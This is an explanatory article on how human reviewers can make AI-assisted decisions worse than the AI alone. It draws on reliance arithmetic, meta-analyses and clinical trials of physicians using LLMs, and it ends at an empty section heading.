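# When the human partner makes an AI-assisted decision worse: partial, outdated and misjudged expertise, and poor communication

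## What does it mean for a person to make an AI-assisted decision worse?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system examines a case and proposes an answer, and a person then makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious region, or a lender sees a predicted risk of default beside a loan application. Federal pretrial officers in the United States see a risk assessment before they set bail (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*). Organisations that use AI this way mostly expect the person to catch its mistakes, and sometimes the person does. But a person can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, accept a wrong answer, or describe the case so badly that the AI has little chance of answering well.

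A human in the loop is someone who must approve, change or supply something before an AI system's output takes effect. They override the AI when their final decision departs from its recommendation. A joint decision is the final decision of a person who has seen or used the AI's output, whether or not they override it. Here it is judged against the AI alone, meaning the result if the AI's answer had taken effect with no human change.

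### Why organisations keep a person in the loop

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons a regulator might want a person in an automated process, the most obvious of which is to catch errors. They cite the example of MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to flag people for fraud, charge them and begin taking their wages and tax refunds, without human involvement. A later audit put its error rate at 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong. That rate is still very high, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, but people who ask for a human check have this kind of improvement in mind.

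A person may also know something the AI does not. Software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that the patient can receive a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness, or that the hospital has no blood, should adjust the estimate. McLaughlin and Spiess build their model of hiring around such private information, such as what a manager learns by talking to an applicant. This is probably the most durable argument for involving a person in the decision, since better reasoning by the AI does not make up for a fact it never received.

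Soeffker and Shyshova (2025) observe that designers usually assign the final decision to people for legal, safety and moral reasons, and they ask whether that is appropriate where the human is known to be the less reliable party. Some laws now require human oversight. A person can be responsible for a decision without being at fault when it goes wrong. Crootof and colleagues recount the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards, and the helmsmen missed the notice showing which station had steering control because it was too small. The Navy found the captain at fault and went on buying a modified version of the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against scapegoating people for failures outside their control. Even when a person has been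 shown to make a decision worse, the cause may well lie in the design of the job.

Several other roles on the list have nothing to do with accuracy, such as slowing a process down, preserving somebody's job, and treating the people affected with dignity. A person who makes decisions somewhat less accurate may still be worth having for one of these reasons. The trouble comes from assuming that including a person automatically makes decisions more accurate as well. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), claims that a human in the loop ensures both oversight and better performance are so common online that they dominate AI-generated search summaries of the subject.

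### Worse than the AI alone, or worse than the person alone

Whether performance is better depends on what it is compared with, and people often confuse two comparisons. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use the term "human augmentation" when the joint decision is better than the person's alone, and "human-AI synergy" when it is better than both the person's alone and the AI's alone. Synergy is more commonly called complementarity.

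A joint decision can easily be better than the person's alone (augmentation) without also being better than the AI's alone (complementarity). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time unaided and 69% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In an experiment on bird images with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, found the same two patterns among clinicians.

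| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Joint decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Reading electrocardiograms (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Finding spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | Campagner and colleagues |

We can measure what the AI added by comparing the joint decision with the person's decision alone, and what the person added by comparing it with the AI's decision alone. For hotel reviews and ECGs, the person's contribution is negative. A hospital that is not allowed to automate a diagnosis has good reason to measure the AI's contribution, because its realistic alternative is an unaided doctor. But a comparison with the unaided doctor cannot show whether the doctor is making good advice worse. In-Mind's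 *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* makes this argument for highly accurate systems, and describes the problem with the German verb *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it.

A joint decision can also be worse than the one the person would have made alone, which Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call impairment in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, the person and the AI draw partly on the same evidence, but the person treats the AI's recommendation as independent. For example, a doctor who has read a blood test might take a recommendation based largely on that test as a second opinion, and so count the test twice. Amin and colleagues prove that when the overlap in evidence is moderate, a weak AI can leave the person worse off than no AI, because the harm from double-counting outweighs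 the benefit of the little new information the AI adds. A stronger AI adds enough new information to outweigh that harm. The rest of the argument here mostly concerns cases where the person's judgement damages the AI's advice, rather than cases like this one, where the advice harms the person's judgement.

### The arithmetic

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, sort yes-or-no decisions into four kinds, by whether the AI's recommendation was right and whether the person followed it. The AI's own accuracy is the share of decisions in which its recommendation was right, whether or not the person followed it. The accuracy of the joint decision is the share in which the person followed a right recommendation or overrode a wrong one. Joint accuracy minus the AI's accuracy therefore equals the share of decisions in which the person overrode a wrong recommendation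 minus the share in which they overrode a right one.

The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of whether a person makes decisions better or worse. Suppose an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and the person overrides it in three. The joint decision is right in all ten cases if those three were the AI's mistakes, but in only four if the AI was right in all three.

To compare people and systems it helps to turn the counts into rates. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Let *u* be the share of its correct answers that the person turns into errors, and *o* the share of its wrong answers that end as errors. Of the AI's correct answers, the fraction 1 − *u* survives. Of its wrong answers, the fraction 1 − *o* ends up right. Therefore:

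joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

Subtracting *a* gives the person's net contribution, (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) − *au*. The person improves on the AI only if

(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) > *au*

which is to say, only if the errors they repair outnumber the errors they introduce.

The rate of under-reliance, *u*, covers wrong final decisions made because the person rejected or ignored correct AI advice. The rate of over-reliance, *o*, covers those made because the person accepted wrong AI advice. When there are more than two options, *o* also includes cases where the person rejects a wrong answer and picks another wrong one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "appropriate reliance" only for telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, raises *o*. Algorithm aversion, the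 tendency to distrust or discount an algorithm's advice even when it is the more accurate source, raises *u*.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a person changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones and leaves 70% of its wrong answers uncorrected. In 1,000 cases, the AI gets 900 right, and the person turns 45 of those into errors. The AI gets the other 100 wrong, and the person corrects 30. Together they get 855 + 30 = 885 right, or 88.5%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. If the person would have scored, say, 80% unaided, everyone involved will feel that the collaboration is working, and it does improve on the person's unaided score.

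A person can make decisions worse by overriding only a small share of the AI's correct answers. In the worked example, the person overrides one correct answer in twenty and fixes a larger share of the wrong ones. But correct answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the person still spoils more answers than they fix. Campagner and colleagues call the break-even condition Human Correction: when the person prevails over the AI, the AI must be wrong more often than right. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for complementarity when the AI is the more accurate partner and the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree. The worked example fails the condition because only 30 of the 75 overrides, or 40%, are right.

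Raise the AI's accuracy to 0.99 and leave *u* at 0.05. The person now spoils 4.95% of all cases, while the AI's mistakes make up only 1%. Even someone who caught every single one of them would finish at 0.9505. No skill at catching errors closes that gap; the only remedy is to override fewer correct answers. Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives the largest *u* a person can afford:

| AI's accuracy (*a*) | Largest *u* if the person catches every AI error | Largest *u* if 70% of AI errors stand |
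|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 42.9% | 12.9% |
| 0.80 | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

A person with fixed *u* and *o* improves on an AI only if the AI's accuracy *a* is below (1 − *o*)/(1 − *o* + *u*), which is about 0.857 for *u* = 0.05 and *o* = 0.70. The same reviewer therefore helps an AI that is right 80% of the time and harms one that is right 90% of the time. Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route: if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not, the AI alone will eventually outperform the AI and person together. In practice, *u* and *o* are unlikely to stay fixed. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on highly accurate systems and too little on weaker ones, so a better AI may well lower *u* and raise *o*.

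The example's value of *o* seems realistic. In one condition of the experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 29.1% of the AI's wrong recommendations, which puts *o* at about 0.71. They followed 83.8% of the correct ones, so *u* was about 0.16, three times the figure in the example. People with those rates would make less accurate decisions than the AI alone if it was right more than about 64% of the time. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the AI's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI had right. On items it had wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

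In the ECG study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the output of a simulated AI, and then made a final decision. Many workplaces skip the first step, which makes it impossible to tell whose mistake an error was. From the counts that Campagner and colleagues publish, *u* is 102 out of 588, or 0.17, and *o* is 180 out of 252, or 0.71. In all 102 cases counted in *u*, the clinician started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it after seeing the correct one. Of the 180 AI errors that stood, only 12 were cases in which a clinician gave up a correct diagnosis. In the other 168, the clinician had already made the same mistake unaided. So a high *o* may mean that people have no better answer of their own, rather than that they are deferring to the AI.

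In the X-ray study, *u* was 0.11 and *o* only 0.14, and the orthopaedists corrected 55 errors while introducing 25. The study was small, with seven orthopaedists and twelve images, but they met the condition comfortably. They were about as accurate as their AI but made different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proves, for a model in which two partners each give an answer and a level of confidence, that no rule for combining the answers can beat the better partner once their errors coincide too often.

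### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula depends on each case having one right answer that somebody eventually learns. This condition suits diagnosing a fracture better than choosing a prison sentence. Crootof and colleagues point out that the right decision can vary with the context and the person judging. Even where a right answer exists, it may arrive late or never, and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, stress that complementarity is therefore measured afterwards. A doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI on the current patient. They add that complementarity is relative, so two poor decision-makers can achieve it by performing slightly less poorly together than either does alone, and that an average gain can hide a loss for some group of people.

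The formula also counts every error as equally bad, which is often false. McLaughlin and Spiess give separate weights to turning away a good worker and hiring a bad one. Weighting errors this way can reverse the formula's result. In the worked example, the reviewer repairs 30 errors and introduces 45, so they reduce the total harm if a repaired error is, on average, more than one and a half times as harmful as an introduced one. If the 30 are missed cancers and the 45 are needless follow-up scans, most people would want to keep the reviewer. If the 30 are needless scans and the 45 are missed cancers, the reviewer is far more harmful than a drop from 0.90 to 0.885 suggests.

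### Four weaknesses

Four weaknesses in the human partner account for much of the damage, and they act on the rates differently.

- Too little knowledge mainly raises *o*, because a person who could not have solved the case has little to check the AI's answer against.
- Outdated knowledge raises *u* when the person "corrects" a current answer back to an old one, while deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided skill after a period of working with AI, raises *o*.
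- Misjudged ability is a failure of calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, and it raises *u* in people who overrate themselves and *o* in people who underrate themselves.
- Poor communication can raise either rate, as when a person misreads a sound recommendation or fails to ask about something that would have exposed a bad one.

Poor communication can also lower *a* itself, a harm that *u* and *o* do not measure. This matters most with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they answer from what the user tells them. Suppose a model would be right 90% of the time given a full description of the case, but the user leaves out details and its accuracy falls to 80%. With *u* = 0.05 and *o* = 0.70 as before, the joint decision is right 82% of the time. That is two percentage points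 better than the AI's actual answers, but eight points worse than the answers it would have given with a full description.

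## How often do people working with AI do worse than the AI alone?

In published experiments, people working with AI do worse than the AI alone about half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 315 results from decision tasks that researchers had scored by accuracy, and in 150 of them (48%) the joint decision was less accurate than the AI's alone. That share depends on which tasks researchers chose to study, so it is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. The most important factor is whether the person or the AI is better at the task. On average, people make the decision worse when the AI is better at the task, and improve it when they are the better partner.

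### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. They looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, because some experiments had several groups or measures.

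Percentages of correct answers and quality ratings out of seven are on different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation (how widely the scores of individual participants spread), with a small correction for small samples:

*g* ≈ (average joint score − average baseline score) / standard deviation

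Suppose people working alone average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If people working with the AI average 76.4%, *g* is 0.64. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. *g* is hard to translate back into errors avoided, because the same five-point gap gives a larger *g* when participants' scores vary less.

The baseline can be the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of them did better on average in that experiment:

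| Joint decision compared with | All results (370) | AI stronger (249) | Person stronger (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| The AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |

(When the AI is stronger, "the better of the two" is the AI, so −0.54 and −0.53 estimate the same thing. They differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models. The same goes for +0.46 and +0.40.)

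The study's best-known figure is −0.23, which means that the joint decision was, on average, worse than the better partner would have made alone. This is a stricter test than comparison with the AI alone, for which the overall average is positive, at 0.30, though its 95% confidence interval includes zero (−0.03 to 0.62). Much of that positive average comes from experiments in which people worked with an AI weaker than themselves and improved on it greatly. For an organisation whose AI is more accurate than its staff, −0.54 is the more relevant figure.

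### Why it matters which partner is stronger

Part of the reason is that a more accurate AI is right more often than the person when the two disagree. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, as before, and *h* the person's unaided accuracy. Then *a* − *h* equals the share of cases in which only the AI is right, minus the share in which only the person is right. In the hotel-review experiment the AI was 18 points more accurate, so for every 100 reviews, the number only the AI got right exceeded the number only the person got right by 18. Someone who keeps their own answer whenever they disagree with such an AI will lose far more correct answers than they gain. To match the AI, they have to accept its answer in most disagreements, including some in which they feel sure. For a person who is more accurate than the AI, keeping their own answer is the right default, and each well-chosen exception makes the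 joint decision better than either could manage alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a further reason. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, and people who are good at a task may also be good at telling when to trust the AI on it. Thomas Malone, one of the three authors, said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that a person who is better alone is "probably better than AI at knowing when to trust the AI". This hypothesis is plausible, but it comes from comparing experiments, and tasks at which AI is stronger probably differ from the rest in other ways too. Campagner and colleagues describe another mechanism, which they call the dominance trap. When an AI is much better than its users, they may stop correcting it and let through errors they could have caught.

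Results also varied by type of task. In decision tasks, where people choose from a set of options or give a number, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creative tasks, where people produce something such as a text or an image, the average effect was +0.19. Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, too few to distinguish that average from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

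Explaining the AI's output to people and showing them its confidence are popular design features, but neither made a significant difference. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on particular features of a patient's case, and the AI then produced the assessment. The assessment was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI without that feedback and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were worse than the summaries people wrote by themselves.

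The main result does not depend on any one experiment, since leaving out each in turn keeps the average between −0.28 and −0.19. Publication bias is also an unlikely explanation, because researchers would presumably rather publish successes than failures, which would push the average up. Vaccaro and colleagues did find signs of such bias in the comparison with the person alone, so the benefit of 0.64 may be somewhat inflated.

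### Does the result hold for newer AI?

The experiments end in mid-2023, and many used simple classifiers. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the numbers may not describe work with current systems. The meta-analysis gave some reason to think the loss was shrinking. The average effect, measured against the better partner, was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020, −0.47 for 2021 and about zero for 2022.

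Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 meta-analysis for generative AI only, on an almost entirely different set of studies. With data up to October 2026, people using generative AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers) but worse than the better of the two partners, person or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The interval overlaps the one from 2024, so this is no evidence that the problem has grown, but it is fairly good evidence that more capable AI has not eliminated it.

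One worry about this estimate is that AI agents searched for the papers, judged which to include and extracted the numbers, while the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different company, checked another 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions on inclusion, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. A larger worry is that researchers seldom measure the AI alone. Only 54 experiments did so, compared with 451 that tested people with and without AI, and those 54 may not be typical. Eight of them were outliers, and the average shrinks to −0.20 without them.

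The pooled evidence for medicine is too thin to say much, and the individual trials are more informative. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025 but could combine only two to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with an LLM were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the LLM could have greatly improved or greatly reduced their accuracy. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform it.

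### Trials with physicians

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, and everyone could use conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. For each case, the physicians wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored all of this as a percentage.

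The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Adjusted for differences between participants and cases, the gain was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the six cases three times, and its median score was 92%. Its adjusted score was 16 points higher than that of the physicians without GPT-4, but the confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 30, because there were so few runs.

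So a tool that scored 92% by itself added very little when physicians used it. The trial cannot show why. The physicians typed their own questions, so some may never have received the answer GPT-4 gave the researchers. Others may have seen it and rejected it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that nobody tested the explanations Goh and colleagues proposed.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, used a newer model and a design that partly answers that question. In their trial, called REFINe, 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, named up to three diagnoses for each difficult kidney case they were given. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Clinicians included the correct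 diagnosis in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

Because everyone in the AI group saw the same suggestions, poor prompting cannot explain why the group scored 20 points below GPT-5. In 178 cases, clinicians' first answers were wrong and the suggestions were right. Clinicians corrected 85 of these answers and stayed wrong on 93. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Nearly all of the loss in REFINe therefore came from under-reliance. This may reassure clinicians who worry that they will abandon correct diagnoses because of AI, although 69 answers are too few to show that this error is always so rare.

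Before they saw any suggestion, clinicians in the AI group were right in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group that worked without AI. This may be chance, or people who expect help may put less work into a first answer. Either way, their rise from 25.4% to 57.5% exaggerates what GPT-5 added. The 20-point difference between the two randomised groups is a better estimate.

In other trials, the benefit of the AI fell between these two. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh,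 Bunning and colleagues, 2025) notes that the physicians with GPT-4 still did no better than GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians using the AI in two structured workflows scored 85% and 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians without AI and 90% for the AI alone.

OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5. If clinicians keep accepting only about half of the correct suggestions they need, their results will improve with each better model, but they will fall further behind the AI.

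### Is the AI alone a fair standard?

In all these trials, a physician had already interviewed and examined the patient, chosen the tests and written up what seemed relevant. Goh and colleagues also left out cases that were too simple or extremely rare. An AI alone in a clinic would have to gather the information itself, or work from records that are incomplete and partly wrong. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covered 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, LLMs did better than people in only 33% of its direct comparisons, and less often still when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies tested models that are now old. More realistic conditions could still change which partner is stronger, and therefore whether the person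 improves or worsens the decision.

This is a serious objection to reading 92% or 77.1% as the score an unattended AI would get in a hospital. It is a much weaker defense of how the physicians used the advice, since they and the AI worked from the same prepared case. The 93 uncorrected errors in REFINe also occurred on tidy cases.

However, the physicians and the AI do not always get quite the same material. In Goh, Bunning and colleagues' chest-pain experiment, physicians watched a video of a patient and looked at an ECG. GPT-4 could not read images at the time, so the researchers gave it a text summary that explicitly described a subtle abnormality on the ECG. They doubt that this changed the result, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality. Still, a written case can give the AI a finding that the physician has to notice.

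In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, the researchers refined the instructions for the "AI alone" condition over several attempts, while the physicians had no training in prompting. "GPT-4 with a skilled operator" might therefore be a fairer name for that condition. This difference in prompting affects the explanation of the gap more than its practical importance, because a hospital could build the same instructions into its software. Prompting also may not be the main explanation. It cannot account for the result in REFINe, and Barone and colleagues describe an analysis of physicians' chat logs in which those who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who summarised it or asked short questions.

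Scoring against a fixed right answer also leaves out patients whose illness stayed unclear. A physician who is unsure can wait a day or try a treatment and see what happens, but a written test gives little or no credit for doing this well. Goh and colleagues' scoring may also have favoured the AI because it gave points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis. A chatbot can write such lists much faster than a physician with ten minutes per case, so the 16-point lead may partly reflect more thorough written answers. REFINe is much less open to this criticism because its score depended on whether the correct diagnosis was among the three.

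The most important objection is that physicians often know things that no written case contains. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Campagner and colleagues use "broken leg" for any case in which the person correctly spots the algorithm's error, and describe such cases as relatively uncommon. A trial that gives the physician and the AI the same text removes most of the opportunities for such cases to occur.

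None of these trials measured how often broken-leg cases occur in practice, but we can work out how common they would have to be to close the gap between the AI alone and the joint decision in REFINe. Suppose that in a share *q* of real cases the AI is wrong because of an unwritten fact, and that the clinician knows the fact and always gets these cases right. In all other cases, both perform as they did in the trial. The AI alone is then right in 77.1% × (1 − *q*) of cases, and the joint decision in 57.5% × (1 − *q*) + *q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.16, or one case in six. It seems unlikely that a good written summary would miss something decisive that often, though less unlikely where records are poor, and clinicians will not catch every such case. So I would not assume that clinicians' private information closes the gap, but in some clinics it easily could.

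Some comparisons are also unfair to the unaided person. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system solved 80% to 85.5% of 304 published diagnostic puzzles and 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists and could not use a search engine or consult a colleague. In REFINe, too, the group without AI had no other resources. Such restrictions exaggerate how much an AI adds to a person's work. They cannot explain the results of Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, in which both groups had their usual references and the AI alone still did much better.

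### What the average can hide

In the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 1.19. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.1, almost five times the size of the average effect of −0.23. Large gains and large losses are both common, so a manager can predict very little about a new system from the average.

The people within a single study may differ just as much. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and two people review its answers. The first changes 1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 40% of its errors, reaching 93.1% accuracy. The second changes 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 20% of its errors, reaching 83%. In a study with equal numbers of each kind of reviewer, average accuracy would be about 88%, two points below the AI alone. The researchers might conclude that the reviewers should be removed,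 even though half of them improved the AI's accuracy by about three points.

Neither of the main physician trials can show whether this happened. Goh and colleagues found similar results for junior and senior physicians. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant differences by specialty, experience or familiarity with LLMs, but they warn that their trial was too small to detect such differences reliably. It was also too small to judge individuals, because participants in REFINe completed fewer than six cases each on average, which leaves a standard error of about 20 percentage points on any one clinician's accuracy. An employer would need each person's record over hundreds of cases, with the AI's answer stored alongside the final decision, to tell which reviewers help and which do harm.

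## What happens when the person knows too little to spot the AI's mistakes?

People who know little about a task let through more of the AI's mistakes than experts do. But physicians in several experiments still accepted a large share of wrong advice, sometimes after reaching the right answer by themselves. How much damage this does in ordinary work is much less certain, because researchers usually plant far more errors than a good AI would make.

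### Why a plausible error gets through

To reject an AI's answer, a person needs an independent reason to doubt it. A dermatologist who reads "melanoma" beside a photograph of a mole can compare the mole with the many others they have diagnosed. A patient has only the photograph, the label and perhaps a few rules from a website. If the mole seems to fit those rules, the patient has no grounds for objecting, even when the label is wrong. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the researcher Orson Xu says that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

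The rate of over-reliance, *o*, mixes two things that are worth separating. Let *k* be the share of the AI's errors on which the person would have been right alone, and *s* the share of those right answers that the person gives up because of the AI. If a wrong suggestion never leads anybody to the right answer, then:

*o* = (1 − *k*) + *ks*

The first term covers errors the person would have made anyway, and the second covers errors the AI's advice led them to make. In the ECG study by Campagner and colleagues, *k* was 84/252, or one third, and *s* was 12/84, or one in seven, so the first term made up nearly all of the over-reliance.

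Automation bias raises *s*. Psychologists who study it describe people using a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing", which means relying on the output instead of looking for themselves. The AI's answer can also act as an anchor, so that the person searches for features that fit it and stops after finding some. People with little knowledge are more exposed to both effects, because almost any case has a few features that fit a plausible wrong answer.

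### Comparing people who know more with people who know less

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. A short tutorial taught them the standard warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person then judged 12 photographs with and without the help of an AI that got two of them wrong. The AI raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below its own 83.3%.

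Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also read a short explanation written by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images. The researchers told GPT-4V which diagnosis to justify, whether or not it was correct.

| What lay participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
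| Diagnosis with an LLM's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

If participants were about as accurate on the two photographs the AI got wrong as on the others, *s* was roughly 0.2 without the LLM's explanation and 0.3 with it. If those two were harder than average, *s* was higher.

In one case, GPT-4V justified a wrong diagnosis of melanoma for a benign but irregular mole by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. The explanations cited ambiguous features that matched the warning signs in the tutorial, and rarely included an invented sign. Participants could recognise the warning signs but did not know that harmless moles can show them too, so their limited knowledge may have made the wrong answer more convincing.

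Wrong advice hurt these participants more than right advice helped them, and they benefited overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. With the LLM's explanations, the gains and losses in the table cancel out when the AI's accuracy is about 61%. Below that, lay people who reacted the same way would do better without AI.

The same researchers tested 153 primary care physicians, and wrong AI diagnoses barely changed their accuracy. The physicians had the much harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph, and without help their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. They therefore had few right answers to lose, whatever they thought of the AI. In the terms used above, *k* was so low that *ks* had to be small. In most cases where the AI was wrong, the physicians were probably wrong too, so Zewe's article overstates the result when it reports that clinicians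 caught the AI's errors. The physicians also passed up much correct advice, since their first choice was right in only 33% of cases with an AI that was right in about 80%.

A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The share of people who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 percentage points higher among the students. Xu and colleagues call such people "deferential", but the label also fits someone who ignored the AI and got the case wrong unaided, so part of the gap may come from weaker knowledge rather than greater deference.

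Comparing each person's answers before and after the AI's feedback avoids this problem. In the radiography experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points, about as much as it did for participants as a whole (13.4 points). Incorrect feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the drop for the whole group (4.8 points).

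*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI.

| On the two cases with bad advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
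|---|---|---|
| Wrong both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The radiologists also lowered their quality ratings more sharply for bad advice, so they were better at noticing that it was flawed. Yet more than a quarter of them got both cases wrong. They rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they were just as likely to follow it. Bad advice labelled as a colleague's opinion misled both groups just as much, which suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is a more general tendency to agree with the first opinion people are given. Gaube and colleagues had no group without advice, so some of those who got both cases wrong would have done so anyway.

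In mammography, Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they said was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

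| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. Even the most experienced gave the wrong grade more than half the time in those cases. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI gets right would therefore find it very hard to tell who could catch an error. Every radiologist had the AI's suggestions throughout, so the experiment cannot show how many of these errors they would have made without them.

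### Errors that qualified people miss

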